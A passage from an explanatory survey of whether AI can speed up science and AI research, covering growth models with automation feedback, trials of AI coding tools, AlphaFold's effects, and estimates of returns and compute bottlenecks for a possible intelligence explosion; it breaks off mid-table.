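If the feedback is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before. Growth settles at 1 ÷ (1 − feedback) times the rate it would have without the loop, so a feedback of 0.5 doubles growth. If the feedback is above 1, each round adds more than the last, and the equations predict infinite income by a particular date. Read realistically, this means growth would keep accelerating until something the model leaves out limited it.

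| Share of production automated | Share of research automated | Feedback if β = 3 | Feedback if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| One third | All | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two thirds | All | 1 | 3 |
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 9 |

With β at 3, replacing every researcher doubles the long-run growth rate but doesn't cause an explosion if people still do two-thirds of the work in the rest of the economy. With β at 1, the same change does cause an explosion. Neither result requires full automation of the economy, because θ is 0. If θ is below zero and people must always do some fixed share of the tasks, those tasks eventually limit growth, however good the machines are at everything else.

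(Jones's annotated copy of the chapter marks one step in the proof for partial automation as wrong. It credits the economist Phil Trammell with a correct proof and links to another by ChatGPT.)

Aghion and colleagues also discuss obstacles that could remain even after full automation. They compare the search for ideas to fishing, where a better fisherman doesn't put more fish in the pond. But part of β may come from the burden of knowledge, and if that burden doesn't hold back AI, machines would face a lower β than people do. Physical limits are harder to overcome. Computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while power plants, whose efficiency has a theoretical maximum, improved only modestly. Competition could also be an obstacle, because if a rival product replaces each invention almost at once, companies have little reason to pay people for any research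 steps that machines can't do.

### A forecast based on past automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation contributed to past growth and used the results to simulate the future. They needed to know when machines took over each task, which no official statistics record. They considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature, but gave the job to Deep Research, an OpenAI system that looks up sources and writes reports. For each industry, the system listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far each task had been automated at roughly ten-year intervals.

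By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, they took over slightly less than 2 percent of the tasks people still did. The economists call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it with better instructions.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a company switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

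They then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved as quickly as they did after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of the economy's costs, compared with 42 percent in reality, so further improvements would have saved hardly any money. Similarly, the share of national income paid for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, although computers became far more powerful.

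The 87 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It uses a θ of about −2.3, which means stronger bottlenecks than the −1 in Benjamin Jones's examples. The loss would be 134 percent with a θ of −1, meaning productivity would have fallen, and 57 percent with a θ of −9. The figure also relies on an account of industrial history from Deep Research, an AI system. If automation happened half as fast as Deep Research reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the economists give no figure for the lost growth in that case.

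The logic behind the result doesn't depend on the exact number, and it also applies to research tools. If computers get faster at calculation while people keep all their other tasks, research is like an economy with automation frozen in 1950. If the model is right, we should expect a long record of disappointing gains from faster calculation, and that record implies little about machines that take on new tasks.

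The simulations add research to the model, with β at 3. Researchers use the same goods and machines as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds up research too. In the simulation that follows the historical pattern, growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The results look the same for about 75 years whether people keep 3 percent of tasks forever or eventually lose them all. In the simulation based on the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. It then explodes around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

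The two simulations fall on opposite sides of the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti's own measure of feedback, which allows for bottlenecks, is 0.95 for the historical pattern, just below the threshold, and 2.06 for the computer industry. The small shortfall at 0.95 eventually makes a large difference, because growth would climb extremely slowly to 19 percent a year instead of exploding.

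*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a set of slides from January 2026, assumed weaker bottlenecks than the later version, with a θ of −1. Under that assumption, the historical pattern had a feedback of 1.40 and did lead to an explosion. According to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, full automation would bring infinite income in about two centuries. The historical record therefore can't settle whether growth eventually explodes, because the answer depends on an assumption that economists can't measure precisely. The slow start is more stable across versions, with incomes in 2060 at 19 percent above the old trend in the January version and 13 percent in the later one.

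### How soon machines take over the last tasks

The slow start depends on how long the last human tasks remain unautomated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model contains almost nothing specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, because a breakthrough there is worth the most. AI might also change the idea production function by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β.

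Coey would also add digital workers to the model. These are AI systems whose numbers grow with investment in AI. In the equations, a digital worker is just another machine. Adding digital workers changes the forecast only if they can do tasks that other machines can't, or if their numbers or abilities grow faster than those of other machines.

His objection most relevant to AI research is that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI can improve itself only by first making the whole economy richer. An AI company doesn't have to wait for that, because a better AI system can do more research on the computers the company already owns. Aghion and colleagues describe such a loop in their chapter, where an AI's rate of improvement depends on its own ability. The loop explodes if β is below 1. The estimate for chips is well below 1 and the one for the American economy is well above it, so the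 outcome depends on the value for AI software.

Coey doesn't offer a forecast of his own, and he concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects automation to finish much sooner. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a dementia patient through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. The strength of the human bottlenecks would then stop mattering, because the remaining limits, such as energy, would mostly not involve human labour. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

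He points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. His main evidence is a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing growth in the length of tasks these systems can complete. The chart mostly covers work on computers, so he has to assume that physical work will follow. Robots may make similar progress by 2030, but the chart is weak evidence for that.

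Jones and Tonetti don't seem to have replied directly to either critic. Jones did discuss the speed of automation in slides from May 2026, in which the fast simulation reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. He illustrates his view that the last part of a job can take a long time to automate with self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after they first completed a desert race organised by DARPA, an American defence research agency. But a car has to deal with traffic and weather, and its mistakes can kill people. AI researchers work mostly on computers, where a failed experiment usually wastes only time and money. The disagreement about robots therefore matters a great deal for economic growth but much less for AI research.

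### Where helping ends and replacing begins

Like the compiler, most research tools took over particular tasks from people without eliminating their jobs. Laboratories and observatories employed people to do arithmetic all day before there were electronic calculators, and statistics packages later took over calculations that researchers did themselves. Aghion and colleagues list other research tasks that machines have made easier or taken over, including typing papers, getting material from libraries and solving mathematical problems.

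Jones and Tonetti's model has no separate category for helping researchers. A better computer improves only the tasks that computers do. The person using it becomes more valuable because her remaining tasks are now the scarce ones, even though she is no better at them.

The main difficulty with this description is that people and machines often work on a task together. A programmer might ask an AI for a draft, notice a mistake, and explain the problem again. Coey suggests that better machines could then make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks, which the model rules out. An economist could divide the programming into smaller tasks and assign each one to the person or the machine, but there is no obvious point to stop dividing. Any estimate of the share of tasks that machines have taken over depends partly on how someone chose to list the tasks.

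The line between a tool that helps researchers and a machine that replaces them is not sharp, and it matters less than how many necessary tasks people still have to do and how quickly that number falls. With θ at −1 and plentiful machines, leaving researchers with a tenth of their tasks makes them up to 100 times as effective, and leaving them with a hundredth, up to 10,000 times. Even then, the number of researchers limits progress. When no human tasks are left, that limit disappears, and growth depends on the supply of machines and the difficulty of the remaining ideas.

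Jones thinks a large acceleration requires machines to take over "the vast majority" of the weak links. Calculators and statistics packages took over far fewer of them in research. People still chose the problems, designed the studies and judged the results, and those tasks were enough to keep human researchers the limiting factor. The historical record is therefore a reasonable guide to AI that leaves the same tasks to people, but it contains no example of a field in which machines did those tasks too.

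## What trials and usage data show about AI tools in science and software

Programmers took up AI tools earlier than most scientists, and their work goes through stages that leave records. A developer writes code, saves it in batches called commits, and submits a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared program. The team periodically publishes a release for users. Researchers can use these records to measure how much of the gain from faster coding reaches a finished product.

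### Randomized trials with experienced developers

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

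Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20 percent. They defined each task before it was randomly assigned and counted the time they spent answering reviewers, so wordier code or smaller tasks could not have inflated the result. But they knew their projects unusually well, which left AI less to contribute. The models developers use now are also much better.

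METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18 percent for ten developers from the first trial and by 4 percent for 47 new ones. The uncertainty ranges for the change in task time, −38 to +9 percent and −15 to +9 percent, both include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is larger.

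In a May 2026 METR survey, respondents said AI made them three times as fast at the median but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The first trial makes such self-reports hard to trust, and METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### From code to releases

Studies of usage data cover far more people than the trials, but the developers in them chose for themselves when to start using AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. Using all of them multiplied developers' activity as follows:

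| Stage | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, is usually reported to have risen by 180 percent, and releases by 30 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair because the commit figure includes agents that work alone, which can't release software. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the economists therefore calculated no effect on releases for these agents. Without them, commits rose by 140 percent, still far more than releases.

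Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people do between stages, when they read the new code, test it, and decide whether it is ready for users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. In Benjamin Jones's model this corresponds to a θ of −3, a much tighter bottleneck than his usual −1. If two equally important stages combine with a θ of −3, unlimited output from the first raises the total by only 26 percent. With a θ of −1, it would double the total.

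Some of the apparent loss may come from how output is counted. AI often writes longer code than a person would for the same purpose, so 17 times as many lines doesn't mean 17 times as much useful programming. A release can also contain more improvements than before and still count as one. Both problems would make the bottlenecks look tighter than they are. On the other hand, people may adopt an agent just as they begin a large project, and matching can't fully correct for this.

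The economists then looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps grew quickly on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more slowly on Google Play, and barely at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps, measured by downloads or ratings in their first three months, did not increase on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. People also have limited time to spend on apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps got better. This limit matters less for research inside a company, where a better training method is useful even if only one team adopts it.

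### How one company dealt with the queue for review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened next, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, with no spending limit, and the period includes the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

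Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain all of that rise. When He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they put the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. Their other methods give smaller average effects, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The developers had a target to meet, but they don't seem to have met it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

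Between early 2025 and early 2026, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

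Developers did not undo changes more often, which is some evidence that quality held up. But many defects take months to appear, and He and colleagues did not measure the additional code's value to customers. Evidence from elsewhere is less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI, in which review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than individual output. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds didn't change, but AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging.

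In software, AI has so far largely repeated the older pattern of big gains on one task and smaller gains in results. Chip designers, who met a similar bottleneck in verification, hired more people to check designs, whereas this company gave much of the checking to the same kind of AI that had caused the backlog. The bottleneck was temporary if AI reviewers are good enough, but if they aren't, the company has only postponed the work of finding its mistakes.

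### AlphaFold and the proteins nobody had studied

AlphaFold 2 automated one well-defined scientific task, predicting a protein's structure. Determining a structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 Google DeepMind began publishing predicted structures for free, and the database eventually covered about 200 million proteins.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that scientists kept solving protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold as before, and used its predictions to help with the experiments. X-ray crystallographers can interpret their data more easily if they start from the structure of a similar protein, but unusual proteins often had no known similar structure. After AlphaFold, the use of this shortcut rose by 21 percentage points for proteins with no known relative.

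To measure AlphaFold's effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared proteins whose structures were already known in 2021 with proteins whose structures were not. AlphaFold added little information about the first group and a great deal about the second. The number of papers on the second group rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the first, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. Biologists changed what they study, but the comparison can't separate additional research from a move away from familiar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release.

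Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug research towards proteins with newly predicted structures, at least by 2024. They counted published laboratory tests of whether candidate drugs act on particular proteins. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret. One possible explanation is that companies also want evidence that a protein plays a part in a disease before they look for a drug, and biologists had barely studied most of these proteins. Biologists are now publishing more about them, so drug research may follow later.

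Studies of AlphaFold's users report more positive results. In *Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures than other structural biologists, but published only 2.5 percent more papers. Since the total number of structures hardly changed, much of the difference probably reflects who chose to use AlphaFold, or work that shifted from some laboratories to others. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science*, Google DeepMind supported the study, but Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and the report. The lab describes the effect on applied outcomes such as patents and clinical research as moderate and mixed.

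### More papers, but not more in them

Studies of publications also show a gap between the effects of AI on individual users and on whole fields. Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower. Most of the AI-assisted papers predate chatbots and used more specialized kinds of machine learning. Ambitious scientists with good data and funding may also be quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference can't be attributed to the tools alone.

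In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. After authors started using a language model, their output rose by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background. But among papers with AI-assisted text, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published, so polished writing was no longer a sign of good work. The method detects help with writing, so the higher output may reflect faster writing rather than more findings.

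In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), the economist James Brand analysed the full text of about 70,000 papers from the preprint site arXiv and found no jump in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Established authors put their names on more papers, but that rise mostly disappeared when he divided the credit among co-authors. These results fit the gap between output and progress that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, although counting figures is a crude way to measure what a paper contributes.

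Brand also had GPT-5.4 check 4,800 proofs for mistakes. The number of errors it found rose slightly in 2025, though it should have fallen if mathematicians were routinely using AI to check their work. Some of the errors were simple slips in algebra. Many authors were evidently not checking their proofs with AI, even though it could already help them.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely cited 2024 working paper by an MIT doctoral student, claimed that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more materials. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research. The paper is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that AI speeds up science.

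Scientists who use AI for everything it can do still have to wait for other people and for slow experiments. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points out that a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and that some experiments can't give results until the mice have grown old. He describes a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs, and the company saved much of the time by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, likewise argue that testing becomes the bottleneck once ideas are easy to produce. They expect fields where computers can check the results to advance faster than others.

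### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest example of such a field, because nearly all the work is reasoning and testing a theorem doesn't require lab animals or patients. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a new result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry.

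Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. This removes most of the work of checking a proof. Without Lean, a specialist who spent two weeks on each manuscript would need about 28 years to check 722 of them. Lean rejects any proof with a missing step, which makes it much stricter than the AI reviewers at He's company, which can overlook mistakes. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so specialists will have to check those by hand.

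Correct proofs can also be unimportant. The number 722 measures output, and it will take time to learn how many of the results other mathematicians needed or will use. But a proof of a problem that specialists had tried and failed to solve would clearly be progress. If even a few of the most ambitious results hold up, AI will have gone beyond speeding up routine work and taken over the task that most limited mathematicians, which statistical software never did for economists.

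OpenAI's manuscripts are consistent with Brand's finding that papers contain no more theorems than before. Brand's figures describe what typical authors had posted, mostly by the end of 2025, while the manuscripts show what one company could do with its best model in the autumn of 2026. The difference between them measures how far ordinary use lags behind what is possible.

### Slow adoption or lasting bottlenecks

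If the gains are small because people are still learning to use the tools, they should grow even if the tools don't change. If another step limits the whole process, more practice will only increase the work waiting at that step. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on a field from more than one point in time.

A study by He and colleagues found signs of both slow adoption and a bottleneck. Output per developer rose by only about 12 percent when developers first used AI, but had roughly doubled after nine months. That looks like slow adoption, and it suggests that short trials underestimate what the tools can do. But the models also improved during those nine months, and the study could not separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models. The load on reviewers doubled too, as one would expect if review were a bottleneck.

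A study could separate the effect of practice from that of better models by having some teams keep an older model while others switch, and following both for a year. If the teams with the older model kept improving, practice would explain their gains. The study should measure an outcome near the end of the process, such as the number of features customers still use a year later, because teams can open more pull requests without releasing more software if a later step limits output.

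The easiest way to identify a bottleneck is to relieve it. For example, a company could give all its teams the same AI tools and double the number of reviewers for a randomly chosen group of them. If those teams released much more software than the others, review had been holding them back. If not, the bottleneck would be elsewhere, perhaps in deciding what is worth building.

Comparing two groups of proteins could show, without a new experiment, whether missing biology or drug companies' slowness to trust AlphaFold's predictions has held back drug research. By 2021, biologists had linked the first group to a disease without knowing the proteins' structures. For the second group, they knew neither the structure nor the function. If missing biology is the bottleneck, drug research on the first group should have risen soon after 2021, and research on the second should start only as biologists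 learn what those proteins do. If drug companies were just slow to trust the predictions, research on both groups should have started late.

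## What the history of AI research says about its response to more effort

Trials of AI assistants cover only a few years. AI researchers have been adopting new tools since the 1950s, so the history of their field is a closer precedent for AI-assisted AI research than drug discovery or particle physics.

### Tools that saved time and hardware that allowed larger experiments

John McCarthy designed the programming language Lisp in 1958 so that AI researchers could work with symbols and lists without managing the computer's memory by hand. Later tools automated part of the work of training neural networks, which requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's errors. Researchers used to derive and code the formulas for this by hand, and had to redo them whenever they changed the network's design. From the late 2000s, software such as Theano produced the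 formulas through automatic differentiation, which frameworks such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch later made standard. Researchers also published more of their code, so a newcomer could run someone else's system in an afternoon instead of rebuilding it from a paper's description.

These tools must have saved a great deal of time, but nobody seems to have measured how much faster they made the field.

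Graphics processors had a more visible effect because they changed which experiments were possible. In 2009 a Stanford group reported training large networks up to 70 times as fast on a graphics processor as on an ordinary one. Three years later, a network called AlexNet cut the best error rate in an annual image-recognition contest from about 26 to about 16 percent, after an improvement of only two or three points the year before. Training it took five to six days on two graphics processors, and would have taken about a year at a seventieth of the speed. AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs and some new training techniques, so the hardware doesn't explain all of the improvement.

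In 2022, Karpathy separated the effects of faster hardware and newer techniques by rebuilding a 1989 network that reads handwritten digits. Faster hardware cut training time from three days to about 90 seconds on his laptop but did not make the network more accurate. Newer techniques cut its errors by about 60 percent. He expected further large gains to require more data and a bigger network.

AI developers have kept enlarging their experiments ever since. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing power 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms at least 3-fold. Together these multiply to about 11-fold growth a year. Measured in doublings, slightly more than half of that growth comes from hardware and spending.

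An AI assistant that writes code resembles PyTorch more than a graphics processor, because it saves researchers time but adds no computing power. However, if they use that time to find more efficient algorithms, the result is much like having more processors. The effect of AI on AI research therefore depends partly on how hard those algorithms are to find.

### Signs that ideas in AI are getting harder to find

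*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for signs of the burden of knowledge in AI papers from 1983 to 2023. It covered 5,186 papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, and 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, as they have in mathematics and economics, and they rose faster among the preprints.

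A commenter objected that graduate students now have to publish more papers, and that adding their names to one another's work is an easy way to do it. The author conceded that the post had overstated its case and that the trends were only weak evidence. Another problem is that a 2022 paper in the preprint sample had about a year to collect 15 citations, while a 2013 paper had ten years. The recent papers are therefore likely to be unusually prominent, and prominent papers often come from large teams.

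Crowding may also be making research less efficient. *Position* (2024), a paper about negative results in machine learning, reports that the number of papers in the field doubled about every 23 months and passed 4,000 a month in 2023. Researchers often work on the same problems without knowing that others are too. Since they rarely publish failures, others use computing power to test ideas that have already failed.

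### How fast algorithms improve

Papers and references measure output, but AI also has a fairly direct measure of progress called algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's test score with half the computation, efficiency has doubled.

Estimates of its growth vary widely. The table combines figures from Tadepalli with figures from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025).

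| Efficiency measured | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems (OpenAI's estimate) | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training image-recognition systems (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2012–2022 | 9 months |
| Training language models | 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Running language models | 2024–2025 | 7 months |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 8 years |

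The last figure comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The transformer, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Researchers might have found far fewer improvements if their computing power had not been growing.

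Meanwhile, the number of people doing the work rose quickly. Tadepalli reports that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, though not all of them do research. Across the sector, research and engineering staff grew by about 23 percent a year.

If efficiency improved at a constant rate, research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it fell by about 19 percent a year based on the sector's growth, or 57 percent based on OpenAI's. Even the smaller figure is a much faster decline than the 6.8 percent a year they found for computer chips.

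### What the returns parameter measures

To find out whether AI progress could accelerate despite this decline, researchers estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose a field has used 1,000 person-years of research, and another 1,000 make its software four times as efficient. Efficiency has doubled twice, so r is 2.

In the equation from Bloom and colleagues, r is 1 ÷ β if doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Their estimates of β therefore imply an r of 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the American economy.

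When AI systems do the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same processors run twice as many of them, whereas more efficient software doesn't add human researchers. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months there are two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, progress keeps accelerating and, mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Physical limits would stop the acceleration sooner.

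But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three months and the third four and a half, because the workforce only doubles each time. Doublings speed up when r is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1. At r = 1, the work and the workforce grow equally fast.

### Estimates of r

Forethought and Tadepalli list estimates for several kinds of software:

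| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Efficiency of AI in general (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

Forethought raises its estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for new capabilities and for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting. It then lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because earlier researchers had increasing computing power, which an AI workforce on fixed hardware would not have. These adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range is consistent with progress either accelerating or slowing down.

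Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 92 percent a year by staff growth of 86 percent, both continuous rates, to get an r of 1.07. Other figures he reports would raise r to about 4.4 (using the sector's staff growth) or lower it to about 0.1 (counting only the gains that don't depend on scale). He adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks only people can do must shrink fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

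In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan and colleagues use central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. They average across the areas and calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine would take about 17 months, after which AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as today.

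The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, r stays the same, and nothing else limits progress. It also assumes that doubling the research workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising in a field with so much duplicated work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months with the same r. But the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when AI systems take over from a much smaller human workforce.

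Chan and colleagues point out several weaknesses in the estimates of r. Researchers often measure effort by counting people who published in an area, which misses relevant work in neighbouring areas. Most estimates also measure the cost of training AI systems, although the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the cost of running them. Rising computing power may have inflated the estimates, but most leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including those would raise r.

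### Computing power for experiments

An AI workforce could think of many new training methods and still lack the processors to test them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the computing power needed to run AI researchers from that needed to run experiments and train new models.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, applies two conflicting models to the same data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, these companies used much more of it per employee. This suggests that computing and employees are easy to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 2.58. An elasticity above 1 means that plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

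Their second model counts experiments nearly as large as a company's biggest training runs. These experiments became more expensive relative to salaries because AI models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that researchers were a poor substitute for large experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If that is right, AI progress on fixed hardware can't keep accelerating, even with r above 1, unless ideas get easier to find.

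Neither result is reliable, since the data consist of 27 annual observations, some based on guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed every company used a third as much computing for research as for training. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changed in the second model.

The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. A company with enough processors for ten full-size experiments could run 10,000 at a thousandth of the size. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But an improvement that helps only at large scale might look useless in a small test, and the study behind the eight-year doubling time suggests that such improvements have been very important. AI researchers could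 choose and design experiments more carefully, though it is unclear how far that would compensate.

Training a new model can also take three months or more. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more powerful.

### How many researchers can work at once

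Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run AI systems equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. The usual growth models assume that doubling such a workforce always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large it already is. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one set of changes before they know what to try next.

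AI research has similar delays, since each step of a training run uses the result of the previous step. A million AIs doing research would also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating one another's work. They could share code and experiment logs much more easily than people can, which might allow a large one-time increase in the number that can usefully work together. But copies of the same system tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

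In his model, continued acceleration on fixed inputs requires both an r above 1 and improving methods for dividing up research. If those methods improve as fast as the workforce grows, progress accelerates as in the simpler models. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, progress accelerates more gradually. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it rise indefinitely.

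Trammell thinks automated research will probably still lead to a technological explosion, but says hardly anyone has studied how fast these methods improve. He proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently. The results would show how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination software raises that number.

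### Why falling productivity doesn't rule out acceleration

The next table compares two cases from Forethought, an r of 0.7 and an r of 3. In both, hardware stays fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
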